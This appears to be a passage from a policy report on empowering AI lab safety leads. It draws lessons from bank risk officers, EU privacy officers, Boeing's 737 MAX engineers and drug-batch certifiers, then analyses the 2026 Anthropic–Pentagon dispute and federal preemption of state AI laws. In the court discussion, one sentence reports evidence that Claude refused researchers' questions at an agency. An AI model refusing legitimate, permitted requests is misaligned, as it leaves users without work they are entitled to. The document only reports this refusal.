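| Whistleblower law | The chief executive, but not because of a protected report | Once he has evidence of a serious danger or a breach |
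| White House accord | The lab chooses its own committee and auditor | Whenever the lab lets it |
| Embedded evaluator | The lab, by ending the arrangement | During testing, if the access is good enough |
| Internal audit | The board, at a lab that follows professional standards | After a decision, and before the next one |

A whistleblower's lawsuit could take a year or more, and the next internal audit may be months off, so neither is likely to stop a release that is a week away. A report to the attorney general might prompt a phone call from his office in time, though the office would first have to understand the model. Of the people in the table, only the members of OpenAI's committee could order the company to delay the release, and they could presumably do so in an afternoon.

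But they would need to know about the dispute, and the easiest way would be for the safety lead to call Kolter. SB 53 protects what an employee discloses to a person with authority over them, or to another covered employee who can investigate. Kolter isn't the safety lead's manager and may not count as an OpenAI employee, so a lawyer for the company could argue that the law didn't protect the call. The anonymous channel would be safer, but the law only requires the company to share its reports with directors once a quarter, and by then the model could have been on sale for weeks.

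## What happened when other industries were made to appoint risk and safety officers?

The legal protections for safety staff at AI labs are too new for anyone to have measured their effects, but other industries have had comparable rules for years. The table describes four posts that differ in the holder's powers and legal protection from the company.

| Post | Legal power | Protection |
|---|---|---|
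| Chief risk officer at a large American bank | Reports to the chief executive and to the board's risk committee; no veto | Pay must be consistent with an objective view of risk; no special protection from dismissal |
| Data protection officer in the EU | Advises and monitors; no veto | The employer can't give instructions about the job, or dismiss or penalise the officer for doing it |
| Boeing engineer who works for the aviation regulator | Approves parts of a design on the regulator's behalf | Since a 2020 law, managers who interfere face civil penalties |
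| Qualified person at a European drug manufacturer | The company can't sell a batch without this person's certificate | The company must tell the regulator at once if it unexpectedly replaces the person |

### Chief risk officers at American banks

Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010, after the financial crisis. It required publicly traded bank holding companies (companies that own banks) with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on the board. Congress raised that threshold to $50 billion in 2018. Federal Reserve rules under the Act also required companies with at least $50 billion in assets to appoint a chief risk officer. The officer must have experience in assessing risk and report to both the chief executive and the committee, so the chief executive can't easily keep bad news from the board.

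Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored the risk management of 72 large bank holding companies, which held 78 per cent of the American banking system's assets. The score reflected whether a bank had a chief risk officer, how senior and well paid the officer was, and how experienced and active the board committee was. A score one standard deviation higher, roughly the gap between an average bank and one in the top sixth, was associated with 10.64 per cent lower "tail risk" in 2007 and 2008. Tail risk is the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5 per cent of trading days. If an average bank lost 10 per cent on such days, the bank with the higher score would lose about 8.9 per cent.

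Ellul and Yerramilli warn against relying on the exact figure. They also accept that a cautious bank might both take fewer risks and give its risk officer more authority, in which case the officer didn't cause the smaller losses. Banks that did badly in the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk management over the following decade and didn't strengthen it any more than other banks did, so a bank's general attitude to risk probably explains part of the result. After further tests, Ellul and Yerramilli concluded that changes in attitude couldn't explain all of it.

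*The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017) examined the 157 largest American banks from 1995 to 2010. According to the University of Toronto, where Pernell worked, banks with a chief risk officer made substantially more use of the riskiest derivatives, but no more use of older, safer types. The riskiest included credit derivatives, which are in effect bets on whether borrowers will repay. JP Morgan promoted a chief risk officer in 2002, and by 2008 the value of the assets underlying its credit derivatives had grown more than twentyfold.

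No law then required these appointments. Chief executives made them to show that they complied with the financial rules of the early 2000s and took risk seriously. Pernell and her colleagues suggest two reasons why this backfired. Risk managers had lost influence during the boom of the 1990s and regained it by promising to earn the most profit for a given amount of risk. They therefore already favoured derivatives when they became executives. Other managers may also have taken less care because they assumed that the risk officer was managing the risk. Alternatively, ambitious banks may have wanted both a chief risk officer and more derivatives.

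The two studies can both be right. Ellul and Yerramilli measured how much authority risk managers had, while Pernell and her colleagues looked at whether a bank had a chief risk officer. They also measured different outcomes, and a bank can hold more derivatives and still have smaller losses on its worst days if some of the derivatives protect it.

The officers also had different aims. *Risk Management at Crunch Time* found that some wanted to be an influential expert voice in important decisions, while others wanted to build risk measures into how the bank judged performance. A bank that wants to take more risk can give great authority to an officer who agrees. *The Rise of Risky Derivatives* (Dobbin, 2016) adds that compliance experts have their own interests. They sometimes exaggerate what the law requires, but the banks' risk experts instead offered strategies that secured them a role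 in raising the share price. An AI lab's safety lead could similarly gain influence by finding ways to launch on time.

Neither sample extends to 2015, when the requirement to have a chief risk officer took effect. Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, tested the legal requirements directly. They compared 14 banks that the law required to create a risk committee with 38 that already had one. Risk fell in both groups after 2010, slightly more at the banks that already had a committee. Banks just above the $10 billion threshold were no safer than banks just below it. The study therefore found no sign that forcing a bank to have a committee made it safer, though with only 14 such banks it could have missed a small benefit.

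Balasubramanyan and colleagues compared 19 banks that already had a chief risk officer with four that didn't. The four became riskier relative to the others, by 23 per cent of the typical bank's risk. But this result disappeared when the researchers left out the crisis years of 2008 and 2009. Risk had also risen more sharply during the crisis at the 19 banks, so it had further to fall afterwards. Four banks are too few to show that the requirement made banks riskier, or that it failed.

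Balasubramanyan and colleagues offer two explanations for the lack of effect. Banks may have made the appointments without giving anyone real power. Or the new committees may have made directors look harder at risk, after which some banks cut back and others decided they could take more. *Risk governance*, a more favourable study, examines a practice that banks adopted after regulators intervened, in which the board sets how much risk the bank should accept. It links the practice to better performance and to tail risk. But this too is an association, and well-run banks may have been more willing to adopt the practice.

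JPMorgan Chase had a risk committee and a chief risk officer when its London investment office lost about $6 billion in 2012, as Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* (2012) pointed out. A Senate investigation later found that the office had breached its risk limits more than 330 times in four months. In January 2012, the bank changed how it calculated the office's likely losses, which immediately halved the figure. The chief risk officer and the chief executive also approved a temporary increase in one of the bank-wide limits. This resembles a lab amending its safety framework when a model is about to breach it, except that JPMorgan's risk officer agreed to the change.

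All these studies measure the risks that banks took, but none includes observations of arguments between risk officers and chief executives. A bank's risk may have fallen because its risk officer won more arguments, or because of Dodd-Frank's many other rules.

### Privacy officers in Europe and America

A data protection officer checks whether an organisation handles personal information lawfully. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires one at public bodies and at companies whose main business involves monitoring people or processing sensitive data on a large scale.

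Article 38 of the regulation makes this officer unusually independent. The employer must consult the officer in good time on every question about personal data, provide enough resources, and give the officer direct access to top management. Nobody may tell the officer how to do the job, and any other duties must not conflict with it. An employer that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to €10 million or 2 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

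The chief executive can still reject the officer's advice, though official guidance recommends that the company record its reasons. A company can also dismiss the officer for misconduct or another reason unconnected with the job, so it could use a reorganisation as a pretext. German law largely prevents this by allowing dismissal only for serious cause. In 2018 the German company Leistritz dismissed its officer, saying it was restructuring and would outsource the work. She sued, and in 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Germany could keep its stricter rule as long as it didn't protect an officer who was unable to do the job. Under a rule like Germany's, a lab would find it much harder to remove a safety lead by abolishing the department.

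Enforcement has sometimes been mild. In 2020 Belgium's regulator fined the telecoms company Proximus €50,000 because its data protection officer also ran the departments for compliance, risk and audit, and so had to supervise his own decisions. That is a trivial sum for a company with several billion euros in revenue. A 2023 survey by 25 regulators found that some data protection officers lacked resources or didn't report to top management.

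American privacy officers had no such protection, but some became influential anyway. For *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011), the law professors Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan interviewed nine chief privacy officers whom experts considered leaders in the field. The officers said that the Federal Trade Commission had raised their standing in their companies. The commission can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices, and companies couldn't be sure what it would object to next, so they needed someone who could predict its views. State laws that made companies tell customers about data breaches also helped, because officers could point to a rival's breach when arguing for a bigger budget.

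Nine leaders aren't a typical sample, and people in any job tend to think their work matters. Bamberger and Mulligan also didn't measure whether the companies treated personal data better. Their later book, *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), compared the United States with four European countries. They found powerful privacy officers in both the United States and Germany, although of the two, only Germany legally required companies to appoint one. The legal requirement may matter less than whether the company needs the officer's judgment.

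Their finding seems to conflict with the argument that a duty has to be specific to give a safety lead leverage. The privacy officers benefited from uncertainty about what the regulator would object to next, but they had little doubt that it would act. Where the regulator seldom acts, a vague law probably just gives the chief executive more discretion. If California wins its lawsuit against OpenAI under a similarly broad law, other labs may start asking their safety leads what the state might object to next.

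### Boeing's engineers and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify every new type of airliner in the United States. It has never had enough engineers to check each part itself, so it delegates much of the work to employees of the manufacturer. The FAA once appointed these employees individually, and they reported to FAA staff. Under the system Boeing joined in 2009, the company chose them and its managers supervised them. An FAA office with a few dozen staff oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees doing this work.

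A delegated engineer has power because the FAA may treat the engineer's approval as its own, but Boeing decides the engineer's pay and promotion. A lab's safety lead would be in a similar position if the government asked them to certify a model.

In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed and killed 346 people. In both cases, flight-control software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. The U.S. House transportation committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator in 2012 had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and had called the result catastrophic. Several of the Boeing engineers delegated to act for the FAA knew about this, and the committee found no sign that any of them told the agency.

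A year later, Boeing staff worried that presenting MCAS as a new function would lead to more certification work and pilot training, so they planned to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system. One of the delegated engineers agreed to the plan. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey that the committee obtained, 39 per cent of the delegated engineers who replied perceived possible undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about what would happen to them if they reported it.

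The survey covers only those who replied, and perceived pressure doesn't prove that anyone approved an unsafe part because of it. Some engineers may have shared their colleagues' belief that pilots would react quickly enough. But certification took about five years, so these failures didn't come from haste. The engineers had time and a legal role, and the information still didn't reach the regulator.

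Congress changed the system in December 2020:

- The FAA must approve each person whom the manufacturer selects for this work.
- A manager who threatens these employees, or gives them duties that conflict with their official role, can face a civil penalty.
- The manufacturer can't stop them from talking to the FAA.
- Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, and their employees have whistleblower protection.

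Congress also ordered an outside panel to examine the results at Boeing. The panel reported in 2024 that reorganising the unit had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation, but that the company could still retaliate through salaries and the rankings that decided who would lose work first. A law that protected a safety lead only from dismissal would likewise leave room for retaliation through pay.

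### The person who certifies each batch of medicine

European medicines law comes closest to giving an employee a veto. Every company with a licence to make medicines in the EU must have at least one "qualified person", usually a pharmacist or a scientist in a related field, who meets set requirements for education and practical experience. Before the company sells a batch, this person must certify in a register that the company made and checked it according to the law and the medicine's official authorisation. Authorities can begin disciplinary proceedings against a qualified person who neglects these duties, and can suspend them during the proceedings.

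A chief executive can go ahead despite a data protection officer's objection. But if a qualified person refuses to sign off a batch, the chief executive has to fix it, change the person's mind or find another qualified person to sign. A company can employ several, so a more agreeable one may be available. That person also risks disciplinary action, however, particularly if the first refused in writing.

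The veto covers a fairly narrow question. Regulators have already decided that the medicine's benefits outweigh its risks and approved how the company makes it. The qualified person certifies that each batch matches what the regulators approved. Laboratory tests settle many of the relevant facts, such as whether each tablet contains the right dose. A correct certificate doesn't protect patients if the medicine itself turns out to be dangerous.

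It's hard to say how often qualified persons stop a batch against management's wishes, because companies don't have to publish refusals. US experience suggests the power can go unused. US rules give the authority to reject a batch to a company's quality control unit rather than one named person, and the Food and Drug Administration often criticises these units in warning letters for not using it.

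### When a new post changes nothing

A company can appoint the officers and write the policies that a law requires without changing its decisions. Researchers call this symbolic compliance, and Lauren Edelman, a sociologist at Berkeley, did much to explain why it happens. Her *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992) used a survey of 346 organisations to study how employers responded to American laws against discrimination. These laws were vague about what employers had to do, so many employers created equal-opportunity offices and written rules that made them look compliant.

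Edelman didn't claim that every such office was a sham, but she worried more that courts would accept the office itself as proof of fair treatment. She and four colleagues later examined 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges had increasingly deferred to employers' internal procedures without looking closely at whether they worked. Similarly, after an accident at an AI lab, its lawyers could point to its safety lead as evidence that the company took reasonable care, even if the chief executive had ignored that person for years.

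Other research on discrimination is more encouraging about giving someone responsibility. Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly, in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), followed 708 private workplaces from 1971 to 2002. Diversity training and evaluations of managers did little to bring more women and Black employees into management. Employers saw the broadest gains after making a person or committee responsible for the goal. Some programmes also worked better at employers that had affirmative-action duties as federal contractors. However, the success of a lab's safety lead is harder to measure, because nobody can count prevented disasters the way they can count managers.

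In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied American industrial sites under the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Sites that had committed to finding and correcting their own violations were more likely to follow through if regulators closely watched them and their competitors. They were less likely to do so if they had made the commitment under an explicit threat of punishment, or if they had a poor record to begin with.

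Short and Toffel argue that threats can weaken a company's own wish to comply, which challenges the view that a mandate works mainly through fear. But they also conclude that voluntary promises can't replace ordinary enforcement. A lab that writes a framework because it believes in one may follow it more closely than a lab that writes one to avoid a lawsuit, provided that somebody inspects both. Their study is observational, so sites that volunteered without a threat may already have been better run.

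In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a study by the research organisation RAND, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compared American security rules in several industries, including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They found that companies complied less widely when the body in charge, the requirements, the checks on compliance or the penalties were weak. In many competitive industries, companies had spent too little on security until they were required to do more. Electricity companies, for instance, relied on voluntary reliability standards after a 1965 blackout that cut off more than 30 million people. Congress made such standards enforceable only after further blackouts, including a larger one in 2003.

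Some schemes didn't rely on penalties. Cloud companies accept the government's security requirements because they can't otherwise sell to federal agencies. A security manager there can tell the chief executive that a shortcut would lose the company a customer.

Mitch and colleagues couldn't determine which scheme produces the best security, because companies publish too little about their failures. They also spoke to relatively few people working at AI labs at the time. Their work describes what a complete scheme contains, but it offers little evidence that such a scheme strengthens an officer's position inside the company.

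### What carries over to AI labs

A safety lead can't certify a model the way a qualified person certifies a batch of medicine. There is no approved recipe to compare it with, and experts disagree about what a test for deception or for help with biological weapons should contain. If the law made safety leads sign that a model was "safe", careful ones might always refuse and the rest would be guessing. They could reasonably certify narrower facts, for example that the lab had finished the tests in its framework, that the model on sale was the one it had tested, and that the safeguards were switched on. A veto based on those facts would have helped a safety lead whose chief executive wanted to stop an eight-week test after four weeks. It wouldn't help one who still thought the model was dangerous after the lab had finished every test.

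A safety lead at a frontier lab has only a handful of possible employers, all of whom may hear that he is difficult. Europe has many drug manufacturers, so a qualified person who loses a job over a refusal can take a recognised qualification elsewhere. This is a reason to protect the safety lead more strongly. But the small number of labs also makes oversight easier, because a regulator can watch five or six companies much more closely than thousands of factories. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors permanently at America's commercial nuclear plants, and a similar arrangement at each frontier lab wouldn't need many people. Short and Toffel's results suggest that close attention to every competitor would help.

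Researchers will also find it very hard to tell whether a mandate works, because there are so few labs. Balasubramanyan and colleagues couldn't learn much from four banks that lacked a risk officer. If a law made every frontier lab appoint a protected safety officer, researchers would have perhaps half a dozen companies to study and no similar company outside the law to compare them with.

Bank traders make decisions even faster than AI labs do, so banks set limits in advance and require any breach to go to someone more senior. A lab could handle test results and security alarms the same way. JPMorgan's loss shows that this system can fail when people ignore a breach or change the measurement. Neither the person who set a limit nor the chief executive should be able to relax it alone during a dispute.

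The gap in expertise is probably the most serious difference. Drug regulators employ many people who understand how a factory should work, whereas most experts on frontier models work for the labs. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a writer called Mark proposes a body like FINRA, which oversees stockbrokers, with independent directors and industry representatives on its board. It could pay market salaries and borrow safety researchers from the labs to help write audit rules. He accepts that the labs might come to control it. Boeing's experience makes this a real concern, because the borrowed researchers would presumably return to the labs they had helped write rules for.

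The FAA had far more expertise in aircraft than any government now has in frontier AI, but the House committee found cases in which FAA managers had sided with Boeing against the agency's own technical specialists. So when a safety lead takes a warning to a regulator, the official who understands it also needs some influence inside the agency.

Stix and colleagues consider work with dangerous pathogens one of the closest parallels to AI, because the harm could spread quickly and be irreversible. American laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens must name a "responsible official", whom the government approves after a security check. The official must have the authority to act for the institution and must make sure that it follows the rules. These rules apply while the pathogen is still inside the building, whereas the drug manufacturer's certificate is needed only when a product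 is about to leave. The difference matters for AI because an AI lab can use a model for months before releasing it.

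## Can government pressure make a lab less careful?

Regulators in banking, aviation and medicine push companies to take more care, but governments also buy AI models, and a customer may want fewer limits on a product than its maker does. In 2026 the US Defense Department told Anthropic to drop two limits on military use of its models, and tried to cut the company off from federal business when Anthropic refused.

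### What the Pentagon wanted removed

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company. Military users had to accept a usage policy that allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and couldn't see how the department used the model.

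In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Dario Amodei explained why in a long email exchange with Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing and that a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, Anthropic believed that existing law hadn't anticipated what AI makes possible, and that the model might collect more about Americans than its user intended. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

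Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met him on 24 February 2026, the day Anthropic's new safety policy took effect without the old pledge to pause. No public evidence connects the two events. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other suppliers had never raised them. He said that if the company did not accept by 5 pm on 27 February, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might compromise military systems. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private companies for national defence, to make Anthropic provide Claude without the limits.

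Amodei replied publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. On 27 February, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments that depended on it up to six months to do so. Hegseth then announced the designation and wrote that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Read literally, his post covered the cloud companies that supply Anthropic's computing power, because they also sell to the military.

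According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, department spokesman Sean Parnell said it had "no interest" in the uses Anthropic feared: mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, and autonomous weapons without human involvement. The department objected to a supplier setting the limits. Michael said Anthropic had suggested in December that the department call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of them. He also warned that Anthropic might disable or alter a model during an operation.

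The objection to real-time approval is serious, because a commander can't wait for a lab to answer the telephone. The warning about sabotage was much weaker. Anthropic showed that it can't alter or shut down a model once the department has installed it, and the government's lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any comparable model. On 4 March, two days after writing his warning, Michael emailed Amodei to say "we are very close here".

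### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the department had relied on two different laws. Judge Rita Lin in California blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for the company on 27 August. She held that officials had violated Anthropic's constitutional right to free speech by punishing it for criticising them in public, and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. The law in her case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", and she found no evidence that Anthropic was one. The department could still choose another supplier.

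The federal appeals court in Washington ruled the opposite way on 25 September, by two votes to one, in a case under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers manipulation by "any person". Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable. The majority relied on evidence that Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms. The dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent.

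The majority also treated the department's failure to give the required notice as harmless, and concluded that Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, rather than its public advocacy, had led to the designation. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* adds that the majority thought the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain military operations, even if the company couldn't alter the model afterwards. This should worry safety staff, who train models to refuse dangerous requests, because on this reading the government could treat that training as a supply-chain risk when it wants the model to comply. The law covers only federal purchasing, so a lab could keep the training for its other customers.

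Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It wrote in its petition that the ruling "presumptively reaches every government contractor", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reported that the administration opposed a rehearing on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision when he wrote on 20 November. Until it acts, the department can keep Claude out of its contracts under one law, while Judge Lin's permanent injunction blocks the broader measures.

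### When the chief executive and safety staff agree

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, led its refusal. Judge Lin named no safety lead in describing the negotiations, but Amodei based his arguments on Claude's training and testing, which are largely the work of safety staff. Nobody at Anthropic is known to have urged him to accept the Pentagon's terms. He and the safety staff therefore seem to have agreed, although the staff's views aren't on record.

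The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief supporting Anthropic from employees of two rival labs, OpenAI and Google, who signed in their personal capacities. Signing it doesn't prove that they opposed their own employers' military work.

A demand from outside can put a lab's chief executive and its safety lead on the same side, even if they often disagree about launches. At Anthropic, a veto for the safety lead would have changed nothing, since Amodei was already refusing. A law limiting the customer would have helped them both. If Congress had banned autonomous killing by AI, "all lawful uses" would have excluded it, and Amodei wouldn't have had to insist on a separate term prohibiting it.

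At a lab whose chief executive wanted the contract, the same pressure would weaken the safety lead's position. The chief executive could say that refusing might get the company banned. The general counsel might support the safety lead in a dispute over California's law, but in this case could advise accepting the clause. If a ban cut the imaginary lab's annual revenue of $40 billion by 5 per cent, the lab would lose $2 billion, or 2,000 times California's maximum fine for one violation.

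The chief executive could also say that someone else will take the work. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the ban on Anthropic. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei reportedly dismissed the safeguards in that deal as "safety theater", but his company, Anthropic, competes with OpenAI and had just lost the Pentagon as a customer.

It is harder to judge whether the pressure made Anthropic itself less careful. The company dropped most of the restrictions the department disliked, though some may have served little purpose for a military customer. It kept the other two at considerable risk. It told Judge Lin that the ban could cost it billions in revenue, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026).

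Opponents may also use a lab's openness about danger against it. In November, a think tank close to Trump cited Anthropic's own statements about the threats from frontier AI when it asked the appeals court to refuse a rehearing, according to Foretek (2026), in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*.

Political pressure can also reach a company's board. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, on 12 November in a scandal unrelated to model safety. Five days later, the board said it didn't intend to bring him back. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the board reversed that decision by 23 November, after Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the directors. If a lab's board removed a chief executive over safety, its directors might face similar pressure.

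### The administration's case against slowing down

Trump's officials have opposed slowing AI development since early in his second term. Vance told a Paris summit in February 2025 that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Hegseth promised "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism" in his January 2026 AI strategy.

The administration believes that the country that leads in AI will have a lasting military and economic advantage. Scott Bessent objected to any pause on the grounds that American restraint would hand the lead to China without making the technology less dangerous. The United States was also fighting a war with Iran during the dispute with Anthropic. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reported that the appeals court in Washington mentioned an "active military conflict" when it refused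 in April to suspend the designation.

Even when a lab has no rival, delay keeps people from any help AI could give in finding medicines or repairing vulnerable software. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would be worth about $600 billion to the federal budget by 2035. About $561 billion of this would be tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The estimate depends on the group's own assumptions and covers state AI laws generally, so it is little evidence of what would be lost through a few more weeks of testing.

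Officials also distrust rules that large companies request. Vance said in Paris that when a massive incumbent asks for safety regulation, governments should ask whether the public or the incumbent would benefit. A lab with billions in revenue can afford lawyers and auditors, while a new competitor may not be able to. This objection is weaker against the state laws on frontier models, which require a safety framework only from companies with more than $500 million in revenue. It is stronger against a licensing agency, because a large lab would have more time and money to cultivate the agency's officials.

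The administration may look inconsistent for rejecting regulation while using such severe measures against Anthropic. Its supporters can reply that both follow from the principle that the elected national government, not companies or individual states, should make these decisions. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, writes that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a company keeping control over lawful military uses of its technology. That is a reasonable argument for changing suppliers, but it doesn't explain why Hegseth needed to forbid Anthropic's other customers from dealing with the company.

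### Federal attempts to displace state laws

Congress can override state laws on a subject, which American lawyers call preemption. A president can't do this alone. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and the administration then tried other routes:

- In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. His order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.
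- In February 2026 the White House wrote to Utah's Senate leader that a bill on safety plans, incident reports and whistleblowers was "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill, by a Republican, had cleared a House committee without dissent. It died in the state Senate.
- In March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
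- In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal rules already displace state AI laws that conflict with them.

*EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) points out that none of these is a statute. The state laws on safety frameworks therefore remain in place. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that there was still no comprehensive federal AI law on 2 December 2026.

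The main bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. It would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers about risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. A safety lead in California or Illinois relies on those duties.

After Democrats won both chambers in November, Trahan proposed letting states keep laws that protect people more than the federal law would. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte and add audits for AI systems that help build their successors. Trump could veto the result. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Democrats will have about 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate.

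A law can become a weaker deterrent if companies expect its repeal. In the earlier example, the chief executive accepted a delay costing $231 million because she faced a 30 per cent chance of a $1.2 billion fine. Suppose she thinks there is an even chance that Congress will cancel the law, and any pending case, before a court rules. The expected fine falls from $360 million to $180 million, and she launches. Any chance of cancellation above about 36 per cent would have the same effect. Congress could prevent this by keeping companies liable for what they did while the law applied.

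Colorado's experience suggests that lawsuits can help weaken a law before any court rules on them. In May, the state replaced its 2024 AI Act with a weaker one while lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department were still undecided. The 2024 act wasn't mainly about frontier models, and the state may have had other reasons to change it.

State duties that begin later are the most easily weakened by the prospect of federal preemption. Illinois won't require audits until 2028, so a lab that expects Congress to block the requirement has little reason to prepare, and accounting firms have little reason to train AI specialists. Trahan's revision could have the opposite effect, because a chief executive who expects a federal audit in two years may want clear records now of the safety lead's objections and her own answers to them.

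### Restraints on the government's own power

Officials who have the power to stop a dangerous model can also use it to punish a lab they dislike. Legislators can limit that power in several ways, most of which make it slower to use.

| Safeguard | What it could have done for Anthropic | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|
| A statute instead of executive discretion | Given judges a text to compare with Hegseth's order | Can take years to pass, and is hard to update for new dangers |
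| Published criteria | Told the company beforehand whether a usage limit counts as a risk | Months to write; officials may have no criterion for a new threat |
| Written reasons and a right of appeal | Let it correct the claim about remote control before the ban | Days or weeks for a first reply, months for a full appeal |
| An independent agency | Taken the decision away from the department that had lost the argument | Years to set up, and members must agree before acting |
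| Several jurisdictions | Left some legal duties in place if one government dropped its own | Labs may have to wait for the slowest authority |

The dispute with Anthropic shows that a statute is not enough. Both laws required the department to follow certain procedures before imposing a ban, and it skipped some of them each time. Judge Lin held that the omissions mattered, while the appeals court called them harmless. Judges would have less room to excuse such omissions if the law voided any ban imposed without giving the company reasons and a chance to reply.

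Going to court helps a lab only if the ruling comes quickly. Judge Lin's first order took 17 days, but her final ruling took more than five months and the appeals court's took more than six. A large lab can survive losing a customer for that long, but a small one might give in, so the chance of an early, temporary ruling matters more than the right to win eventually.

A regulator's independence can be fragile. Congress designed the Federal Trade Commission to have five members from both parties. Trump dismissed its two Democrats in 2025, and the commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on its statement about state AI laws. An agency for frontier AI would need members whom a president couldn't easily remove, and enough of its own money to keep operating if politicians cut its budget.

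Rules from several jurisdictions do more to help staff argue for caution than to protect a lab from punishment. If Congress overrode California's law, a safety lead could still cite Europe's Code of Practice for any model the lab sells there. But the Pentagon used two laws against Anthropic, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government "only had to win once". Companies also complain about the work of following many sets of rules. The trade association counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025.

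These delays would be dangerous if a model were already helping someone attack a power grid. Legislators could therefore let officials stop a model immediately, but for no more than two weeks unless they publish their reasons and a judge agrees. Legislators could still require the full procedure before officials punish a lab for refusing to remove a safeguard. A mistaken two-week stop would cost the lab some revenue, but if removing a safeguard led an autonomous weapon to kill the wrong people, no appeal could undo the deaths. The military would rarely need a faster procedure because, as Hegseth told Amodei, it has many other suppliers.
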